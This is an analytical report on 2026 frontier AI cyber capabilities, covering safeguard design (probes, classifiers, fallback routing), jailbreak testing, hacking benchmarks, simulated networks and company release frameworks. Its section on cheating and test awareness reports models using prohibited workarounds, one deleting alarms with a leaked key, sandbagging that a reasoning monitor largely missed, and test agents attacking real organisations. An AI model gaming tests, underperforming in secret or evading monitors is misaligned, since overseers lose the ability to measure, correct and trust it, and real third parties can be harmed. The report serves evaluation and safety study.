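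How much of this evidence applies to Fable 5 depends on which part of the safeguards an attack has to beat. A probe first reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a classifier. The stand-in, Opus 4.8, used the same classifier as Fable 5, so results for the classifier should carry over well. Each model has its own activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. It used the same training data, but says the difference between the probes limits its confidence in the results.

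This limit matters because the classifier, which the two systems share, receives only what the probe passes on. An attack that evades the Fable 5 probe therefore never reaches the classifier. The same attack might fail against the Opus 4.8 probe, and then 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 would not reveal it.

The model's strength also matters. On one exploit-writing test, the Fable 5 safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A stronger model can get more done in 27 turns, so the same delay could be harmless with Opus 4.8 but harmful with Fable 5. Anthropic didn't test this directly.

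The UK AI Security Institute tested the final Fable 5 safeguards instead of a stand-in. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, but by the launch they had not got it to work reliably on long tasks. This suggests that a company should also let skilled outsiders test the real product, however many people have attacked the stand-in. It doesn't prove that the stand-in was misleading, because the institute's testers were experts and the competition counted only completed tasks.

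For Opus 5, Anthropic used a much closer stand-in, an earlier snapshot of the same model. The company is confident that those results represent the finished version, and this is easier to believe when both are snapshots of one model.

### Inheriting an assessment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a published risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than every model the company has already analysed. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company could infer from its earlier analysis that they would not reach any threshold that Mythos Preview had not reached.

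One threshold concerns models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including AI research. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic explains that for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 it relied on a limit carried over from a more capable model. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so it had no such limit and Anthropic evaluated it against the threshold directly.

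A developer can save a lot of work by reusing another model's test result. To assess Mythos 5 for chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran one trial with five teams of three people and another with ten chemists. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the conclusion.

The shortcut covers only part of a release. The Mythos Preview assessment dealt with a model that few people could use, so for the two Opus models Anthropic had to add two risks that come with general availability: a model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside governments. A new model can also behave worse than an older one without being more capable. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to manipulate through prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions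 in material the model reads. Even with the shortcut, the system card for Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages.

Outside readers also concentrate on what is new. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi focused on changes since Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview because the upgrades were small and arriving faster. This is sensible, but it means few people will go back and check the earlier assessment that later ones depend on.

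The reasoning also requires that models can be clearly ranked by ability, which isn't always possible. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos Preview completed an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, while the newer Mythos 5 never did. Opus 5 got one step further than either through a network with basic defences. In automated tests of chemical and biological skill, Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5, so Anthropic needed other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still more capable in that field.

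A model's failures are a poor guide to the order if testers didn't get the best out of it. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected to treating that model's failed experiments as evidence of its limits, arguing that no competent user would have let it sit idle for eight hours, as it did in one expensive study.

Comparisons between system cards can also contain simple mistakes. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.8 had failed to cause a crash in 61.5% of the targets in its bug-finding test. The Fable 5 card gives 61.5% as the success rate, while the Opus 5 card gives 38.5%, which agrees with the original report. Mythos 5 scored 80%, so the apparent mistake made the improvement over Opus 4.8 look less than half as large as it was.

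### Answering blocked requests

When the Fable 5 classifiers block a request, most Claude interfaces pass it to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. A customer whose harmless request is blocked therefore usually gets a decent answer instead of a refusal.

This arrangement is also part of Anthropic's safety argument. The classifiers triggered so consistently in cyber tests that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, which they could already use, and published no separate cyber scores for it.

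The argument depends on how safe the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is. By default, Opus 4.8 blocked activities with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, but it allowed people to look for vulnerabilities. Its safeguards were also much easier to get around than those of Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, the automated attacker completed 57% of a set of fairly simple attack tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. A patient attacker was therefore better off going straight to Opus 4.8, whose modest skill was the main limit on the damage.

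### Opus 5 and the rising fallback

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the Opus line had an uncertain future except as a fallback after Fable 5 appeared. The release of Opus 5 on 24 July changed this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* still placed it behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, but the gap was mainly in writing exploits. In Anthropic's bug-finding test, Opus 5 caused a crash in 79.4% of targets, almost the same share as Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they were inside.

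Opus 5 was too capable for the light safeguards of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic gave it nearly the same ones as Fable 5. Sonnet 5, a weaker model released three weeks earlier, got safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic said this was because Sonnet 5 had much lower cyber skill. Anthropic seems to base the strictness of safeguards on a model's skill, regardless of its price or release date.

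| Model | Cyber skill compared with the restricted model of the time | What the default safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Well below Mythos Preview | Blocked prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Well below Mythos Preview | Blocked the same uses more strictly, but allowed bug finding |
| Fable 5 (June) | Same weights as Mythos 5 | Also blocked dual-use work, including bug finding |
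| Sonnet 5 (June) | Far below Mythos 5 | Similar to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them | As Fable 5, but allowed bug finding in source code |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Same weights as Mythos 5.1 | As Fable 5, but allowed bug finding in source code |

The exception for source code was new. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. It is compiled into a binary, which computers run and most customers receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their own products, while attackers often have only the binary. Opus 5 therefore lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks most attempts to search binaries for them.

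The distinction works fairly well for commercial software whose source code is secret. It helps much less with open-source software, such as OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, where Mythos Preview found flaws, because anyone can download the code. For open-source projects, Anthropic has to rely on defenders to use the tool first, and on the remaining blocks to stop people from turning flaws they find into exploits.

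In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell. Its abilities to find bugs and to write exploits had both caused alarm. It scored 76.7% in the bug-finding test, but by late July anyone could look for flaws in source code with Opus 5, which scored slightly higher. Mythos Preview was much better at producing finished exploits, and Opus 5's safeguards still block that work.

A stronger Opus model can also make Fable's fallback more capable. Anthropic's stated rule in June was to send blocked requests to the most recent Opus model. Under that rule, the fallback would change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in July and to Opus 5.5 in September. Fable could offer no advantage over its fallback at any stage, even as the fallback got better at cyber work. Determining whether the public's access to dangerous skills has grown therefore requires comparing each fallback with a fixed baseline,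 such as Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

The increase would probably be smaller for exploits than for bug finding. If a user asked Fable to write an exploit and the system passed the request to Opus 5, the Opus 5 safeguards should block it again. With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the public was fairly safe because the model wasn't very good at cyberattacks. Opus 5 is good at them, so the public's safety would depend entirely on its classifiers.

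Opus 5.5 increased the risks again because it matched Fable 5.1 on most work. If Anthropic followed the reasoning it applied to Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Opus 5.5 should have safeguards at least as strict as Opus 5's.

Opus 5 also served as a trial for Fable 5.1, as Opus 4.7 was supposed to for Fable 5. Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to find bugs in source code for 39 days before extending the permission to Fable 5.1. This is the best example so far of Anthropic trying a policy on a weaker public model before applying it to a stronger one. The company kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

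### How OpenAI built up its safeguards

OpenAI added its cyber safeguards over a series of ordinary releases, without naming any of them as a test for a model it was holding back. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI began cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2. It added further safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger basic protection for all users and a trial programme for verified defenders alongside GPT-5.3-Codex.

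OpenAI argues against waiting for one dangerous model to appear before building defences, because people can get better attacks out of an existing model by combining it with other software and giving it more computing time for each task. A model that seemed weak enough at launch may become more dangerous even if its weights don't change. This is a fair objection to relying on an interim model's limited skill, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

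Anthropic also tried to reduce a public model's cyber skill through training, while OpenAI trained a separate version of GPT-5.4, called GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refused less and could do more, including searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders. Defenders lose nothing this way, but the ordinary model keeps its cyber skill, so the public depends entirely on the safeguards for protection. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their testers therefore had a more permissive model than the public did, whereas most of Anthropic's outside attackers had a weaker stand-in.

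In mid-April, OpenAI predicted that versions of its existing safeguards would be enough for its next, more powerful general models. It tested that prediction about nine days later with the general release of GPT-5.5. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of another special version for cyber work. In June, the UK AI Security Institute described GPT-5.5 as the strongest fully public model it had tested on expert cyber tasks, although it was behind both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

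OpenAI says little about what it learned from each version, except that it adjusted which sensitive requests its models refuse. In April it warned that future models would need more extensive defences, and the delay to GPT-6 Astra came less than five months later.

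## How a model's hacking ability is measured

Anthropic gave Opus 5 strict safeguards and Sonnet 5 light ones because Opus 5 was much better at hacking. Judgements like this depend on tests, most of which the developer runs itself, and the same model can look harmless or alarming depending on the test.

### Safeguards off, effort high

Testing Fable 5 with its safeguards on would show almost nothing about its own hacking ability, because it passes cyber tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore tested the same weights, as Mythos 5, with all safeguards off. It considers this more relevant to risk, and approved customers can use the model in that state. A successful jailbreak would also give an attacker some or all of that ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly reports scores for GPT-6 Astra with the access that vetted defenders get through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which is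 wider than ordinary customers get.

Refusals that a model learned in training are harder to remove than a classifier. On biology tests, OpenAI therefore counts a refusal as a correct answer, so that it isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

Testers also try to draw out a model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. A model that stops early or lacks an ordinary tool will look weaker than it would be if a patient attacker were using it. For its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a Linux computer with common security tools installed. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, let the same model search the web and take up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and restarted it when it stopped trying or asked for hints.

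Telling a model to keep trying doesn't always raise its score much. On a test called ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points out of 16 when left undisturbed, and 10.75 when an automatic message told it to continue whenever it stopped early. Computing power seems to matter more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has let models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that recent models would probably do better with more tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

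The number of attempts allowed can change a score more than anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds (pass@12), while other tests allow a single attempt (pass@1). Pass@12 is the better guide to what an attacker could do if failures go unnoticed, but pass@1 is better if a failed attempt would get the attacker caught.

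Repeated attempts help less than the formula suggests. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. Sol must have usually solved some tasks and almost always failed others, where a fifth or sixth attempt would probably not have helped either.

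### Capture-the-flag exercises

Tests of a model's hacking ability usually start with capture the flag, a training exercise for human hackers. The organiser hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the player has to exploit the weakness to read it. Marking is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

Scores on these exercises rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). A test soon stops being useful when scores rise this fast. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on OpenAI's professional-level exercises, but it raised the pass rate on OpenAI's simulated networks from 53% to 80%. That improvement, which the exercises did not show, led OpenAI to treat the model as highly capable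 in cybersecurity.

A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is better. Anthropic dropped Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks, for this reason. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a test on web application flaws on which GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 90%.

A second weakness of capture-the-flag exercises is that their designers script the route to the flag in advance and test one technical skill at a time. Harder puzzles wouldn't fix this. OpenAI points out that a real hacking campaign also involves deceiving people, adapting to the defenders and working through messy data, which these exercises don't measure.

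### Tests built on real software

Newer tests use real programs and, in most cases, flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. Anthropic used four of these tests for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

CyberGym gives the model a general description of a known flaw in an open-source project. The model has to find the flaw and trigger it, and gets only one attempt at each task.

Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test gives the model a fully patched program and an entry point for data. Without any hint about the flaw, the model has to find a new one and exploit it as fully as possible. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. Anthropic awards 0.2 for a crash that involves a memory error, 0.4 for a limited ability to change the program's memory, and so on up to 1.0 for control over what the program does next. It considers scores above 0.4 more serious.

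ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that has already been found. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build an exploit. Grading software checks 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats each check with the computer's memory arranged differently, so that an exploit that worked once by luck won't pass.

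The Firefox 147 test came out of a collaboration with Mozilla. Anthropic gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser. The crashes fall into 50 categories, and the model makes five attempts from each, for a total of 250. It has to judge which crashes are useful and turn one into an exploit that reads and copies a secret file. Partial control earns half a point. Anthropic runs only the browser's JavaScript engine, without Firefox's usual sandbox, so an exploit that earns a full score would not be enough to take over someone's computer.

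| Test | What the percentage counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Described flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets scoring 0.4 or more | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Milestones reached, pooling three attempts | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts ending in a full exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

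The 61.5% for Opus 4.8 is the success rate in the Mythos 5 system card. The Opus 5 card gives 38.5%.

The same model can get very different results on different tests of exploit writing. Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of its Firefox attempts, but it reached the top score on only 13 OSS-Fuzz targets, fewer than 2%. In the Firefox test, it started with a collection of known crashes in one program. In OSS-Fuzz, it had to find its own flaw in software that other people had already searched, and many of those programs may have no flaw that anyone could use for a full takeover.

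### One gap measured twice

The choice of test matters most when a company compares a restricted model with a public one. For example, Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while anybody could buy Opus 4.8.

On CyberGym, Mythos 5 scores 5.7 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 and succeeds 1.07 times as often. Somebody who saw only this result might wonder why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. That gap of 79.6 points, a ratio of ten to one, strongly supports the restriction.

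Part of the explanation is that Opus 4.8 already solves more than three-quarters of CyberGym, so no model could beat its score by more than 22 points. CyberGym also gives the model a rough idea of what to look for. OSS-Fuzz doesn't, and the gap in crashes there is at least 18.5 points.

A model's success rate also depends on the length of the exploit, because a full exploit takes many steps and every one has to work. Suppose an exploit has ten equally hard steps. A model that gets each step right 78% of the time will finish about 8% of its attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate difference in reliability at each step can become a much larger difference in finished exploits.

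The Firefox result may exaggerate in the other direction. All 250 attempts concern one version of one program, and many successes may rely on the same few flaws because the model can choose among the crashes. Opus 4.8 also often gained partial control but failed to finish, so it may have lacked only one or two skills. Eight weeks after Opus 4.8 came out, Opus 5 scored 52.4% on the same test, so publicly available models had gone from almost never finishing to finishing about half the time. A pass-or-fail test gives little warning of such a jump. ExploitBench, which awards credit for each milestone, put Opus 4.8 at 40%, which better reflected how close it was.

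The Firefox and ExploitBench results are more relevant than CyberGym to deciding whether to restrict a model, because finished exploits do the damage. But a company could make its restricted model look uniquely dangerous by reporting only those two, or ordinary by reporting only CyberGym, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all four.

### Simulated networks

Breaking one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. Evaluators test the rest with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers that the model has to work through.

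OpenAI's version had 15 scenarios in February 2026. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. The model also found weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't intended. In one scenario, after too many alarms locked the model out, it found a key the testers had left in a log and used the key to delete the alarms. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model then failed the scenario.

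AISI's ranges have become the main outside test of this ability.

| Range | What it simulates | Who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10 attempts each, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | A company network with basic defences, 23 steps | No model as of June 2026, when the best had reached step 21 |
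| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route in | GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished |

The results for Mythos Preview come from a later snapshot of the model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in AISI's first test, in April, an earlier snapshot completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the rise from three completions to six, but the later snapshot was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that a model can improve noticeably without a new release, so a test result may go out of date while the product's name stays the same.

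AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. To solve the Zero Energy range, a model had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network without any login details. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers for the model to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

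GPT-5.6 Sol, public since July, failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. Twelve attempts leave some doubt about Astra's true reliability, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

Both Astra models completed the range in every run they finished, so their results now differ only in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the time AISI published the result, Zero Energy was saturated as a test of whether the best models can get in.

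A router error made the range easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems from the start, when they should first have had to break into the computers on the outside. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside the network, but weak evidence of how they would get in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the error and test one starting position inside the network and one outside.

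### Scores near the ceiling

AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It works out how long a human expert needs for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

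AISI can't say by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI gets a measurable result only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fairly low budget. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. AISI therefore has to hold models back to compare them over time, which conflicts with eliciting their full ability.

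Tests that use old flaws can also overstate a model's ability, because its training data may describe those flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze.

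The fall from 100% to 39.0% combines any effect of memory with a change in scoring. OpenAI's 100% pools the best results of five attempts, whereas it describes the new results as the rate at which the model achieved full control, which is a harsher standard. The new flaws may also be harder. The gap between the two models is much larger on the new test, where Astra scored 3.4 times as high as Sol, compared with 1.3 times on the old version. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so memory can't fully explain its skill.

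Anthropic's newest test, CVE Rediscovery, also relies on published flaws, 1,829 in all. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 therefore missed about 342 flaws, nearly twice the roughly 190 that Mythos 5.2 missed, even though the gap in scores was only 8.3 points and looks small, as it did on CyberGym. The number missed is more useful to someone securing a program, because an attacker could still find those flaws.

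Testing models on current products is one way to avoid both saturation and memorization. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. However, OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without human guidance. The operating system took 12 hours, and the browser took 29, plus another 12 after the experts noticed that the version first tested lacked some of its normal protections.

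These results are hard to reconcile completely because both the targets and the effort differed. Irregular worked without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. If effort explains most of the difference, a model's failure in an outside test is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

### Models that cheat, and models that suspect a test

A model may also get a high score by taking a shortcut. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks with clear rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five used workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. Test designers have responded with stricter marking. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing challenges, a success counts only if a second AI system confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

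Discarding successes that a model achieves in unintended ways makes scores easier to compare, but it can hide real ability. When GPT-5.3-Codex used a key from a log, for example, OpenAI called the behaviour realistic but unintended. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is should probably count such successes separately.

Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. This raises the worry of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to appear less dangerous. Some evidence suggests that models may do this unprompted. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions, and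 in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

OpenAI has tested whether it would notice a model sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment tested its ability to hide sandbagging and gives little evidence about whether it would sandbag without being told to.

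In cyber tests, sandbagging, where a model deliberately holds back, matters mainly when a low score is used to justify less caution. The concern applies to results like the seven FrontierCyber challenges that no model solved, or to a cheaper model that gets lighter safeguards because it tested badly. It doesn't apply to Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench.

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also attack more freely, which is dangerous if the simulation has a connection to the outside world. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running ExploitGym at the time. AISI had a similar accident in July 2026, after it had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, in one case by trying to slip malicious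 code into a public software project. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI could not establish whether the agents believed any of it was real.

AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, and OpenAI now keeps ExploitGym offline too. This is safer, but it may lower scores because the model lacks tools and information that a real attacker would have.

### From a test to a real attack

None of AISI's completed ranges had anybody defending them. In the early ones, the system recorded suspicious activity, but nobody acted on it. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a competent team plenty of time to notice an intruder.

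The limited evidence suggests that models are still relatively weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's smaller challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 100% on simulated network attacks, but 52% on evasion. GPT-5.3-Codex had averaged 53% on evasion seven months earlier. Irregular may have changed the challenges in between, so the two figures don't prove that progress has stopped, but they contrast sharply with the rapid gains in other areas.

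The ranges also leave out work that a criminal has to do, because AISI chooses the target and gives the model a connection to it and a clear objective. Zero Energy is small, has no cloud services or real users, and ran without one of the standard Windows protections because that protection didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

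Other differences make real attacks easier than the test. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real company networks, which tend to accumulate old systems that nobody can patch. The models also worked alone, so AISI didn't measure how much they could help a skilled human, who could choose the target, arrange initial access and leave the model the parts it already does well.

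## How companies decide whether a model may be released

Companies need rules for turning test scores into release decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set out theirs in a safety framework with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

### The written rules

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two relevant levels, High and Critical. OpenAI defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with sensible defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

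A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. Neither level forbids a release, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs.

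Anthropic has two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and the Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP, now at version 3.1, is voluntary and covers the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or global stability. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework exists because SB 53, a Californian law, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its threshold for catastrophe is much lower, at more than 50 deaths from one incident or a billion dollars of damage. A cyberattack could plausibly cost a billion dollars without destabilising the world, which may be why Anthropic's cyber tiers are in the compliance framework.

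There are two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives "meaningful technical assistance" to attackers who use known techniques, but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs operations "completely and autonomously", develops new attack methods and adapts to keep its foothold. The tier helps determine which safeguards Anthropic has to develop before releasing the model broadly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page lists version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026. The *Frontier Safety Framework* treats cyberattacks as a kind of misuse, alongside weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Its main threshold is the Critical Capability Level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the new version added Tracked Capability Levels below that threshold, so that Google starts assessing and reducing a risk once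 it becomes significant. For models with misuse risks, Google also raised the standard of protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's cyber alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, but not the Critical Capability Level.

The companies' levels don't correspond to each other. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own, which sounds much like OpenAI's first condition for Critical. Yet Anthropic put Mythos 5, which did at least as well on its cyber tests, in the lower of its two tiers. That placement may be correct, because Tier 2 requires complete operations and Mythos 5 never completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated industrial control system. But the definitions don't support concluding from the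 labels alone that OpenAI's Critical model was in a different class from Anthropic's.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the benefit of the doubt

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it did so without being sure that the model was.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or stay hidden. It matched a test to each skill and gave each test a "canary" threshold, a score that serves as a warning. Capture-the-flag exercises tested exploits, simulated networks tested automation, and CVE-Bench, which uses web application flaws, tested consistency.

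OpenAI ruled out the High level for any model that failed one of the three tests. Passing all three didn't prove that a model was High, because the tests had no active defenders and their networks were much tidier than a real company's. Every earlier model had failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out the High level and applied the safeguards for it.

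A company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's exercises on finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 72%, below the 75% of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI may also have classified the two models differently because of a very small difference in scores. It had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be High. That model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and the newer one scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. OpenAI may have drawn on other evidence of consistency, such as the simulated networks, where the improvement was much larger. But if it relied mostly on CVE-Bench, luck could have put the two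 models on different sides of the threshold.

When the measurements are this coarse, erring on the side of caution seems right. Wrongly calling a model High inconveniences some customers, while wrongly clearing it would leave a dangerous model without the safeguards meant for it. The decision was also easier because the restrictions were light. Anyone who logged in still got the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and only people who often used the riskiest ones had to verify their identity. If High had meant no general release, OpenAI might have found it harder to accept "we cannot rule it out" as an argument.

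### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April cost it far more, and no written rule required it.

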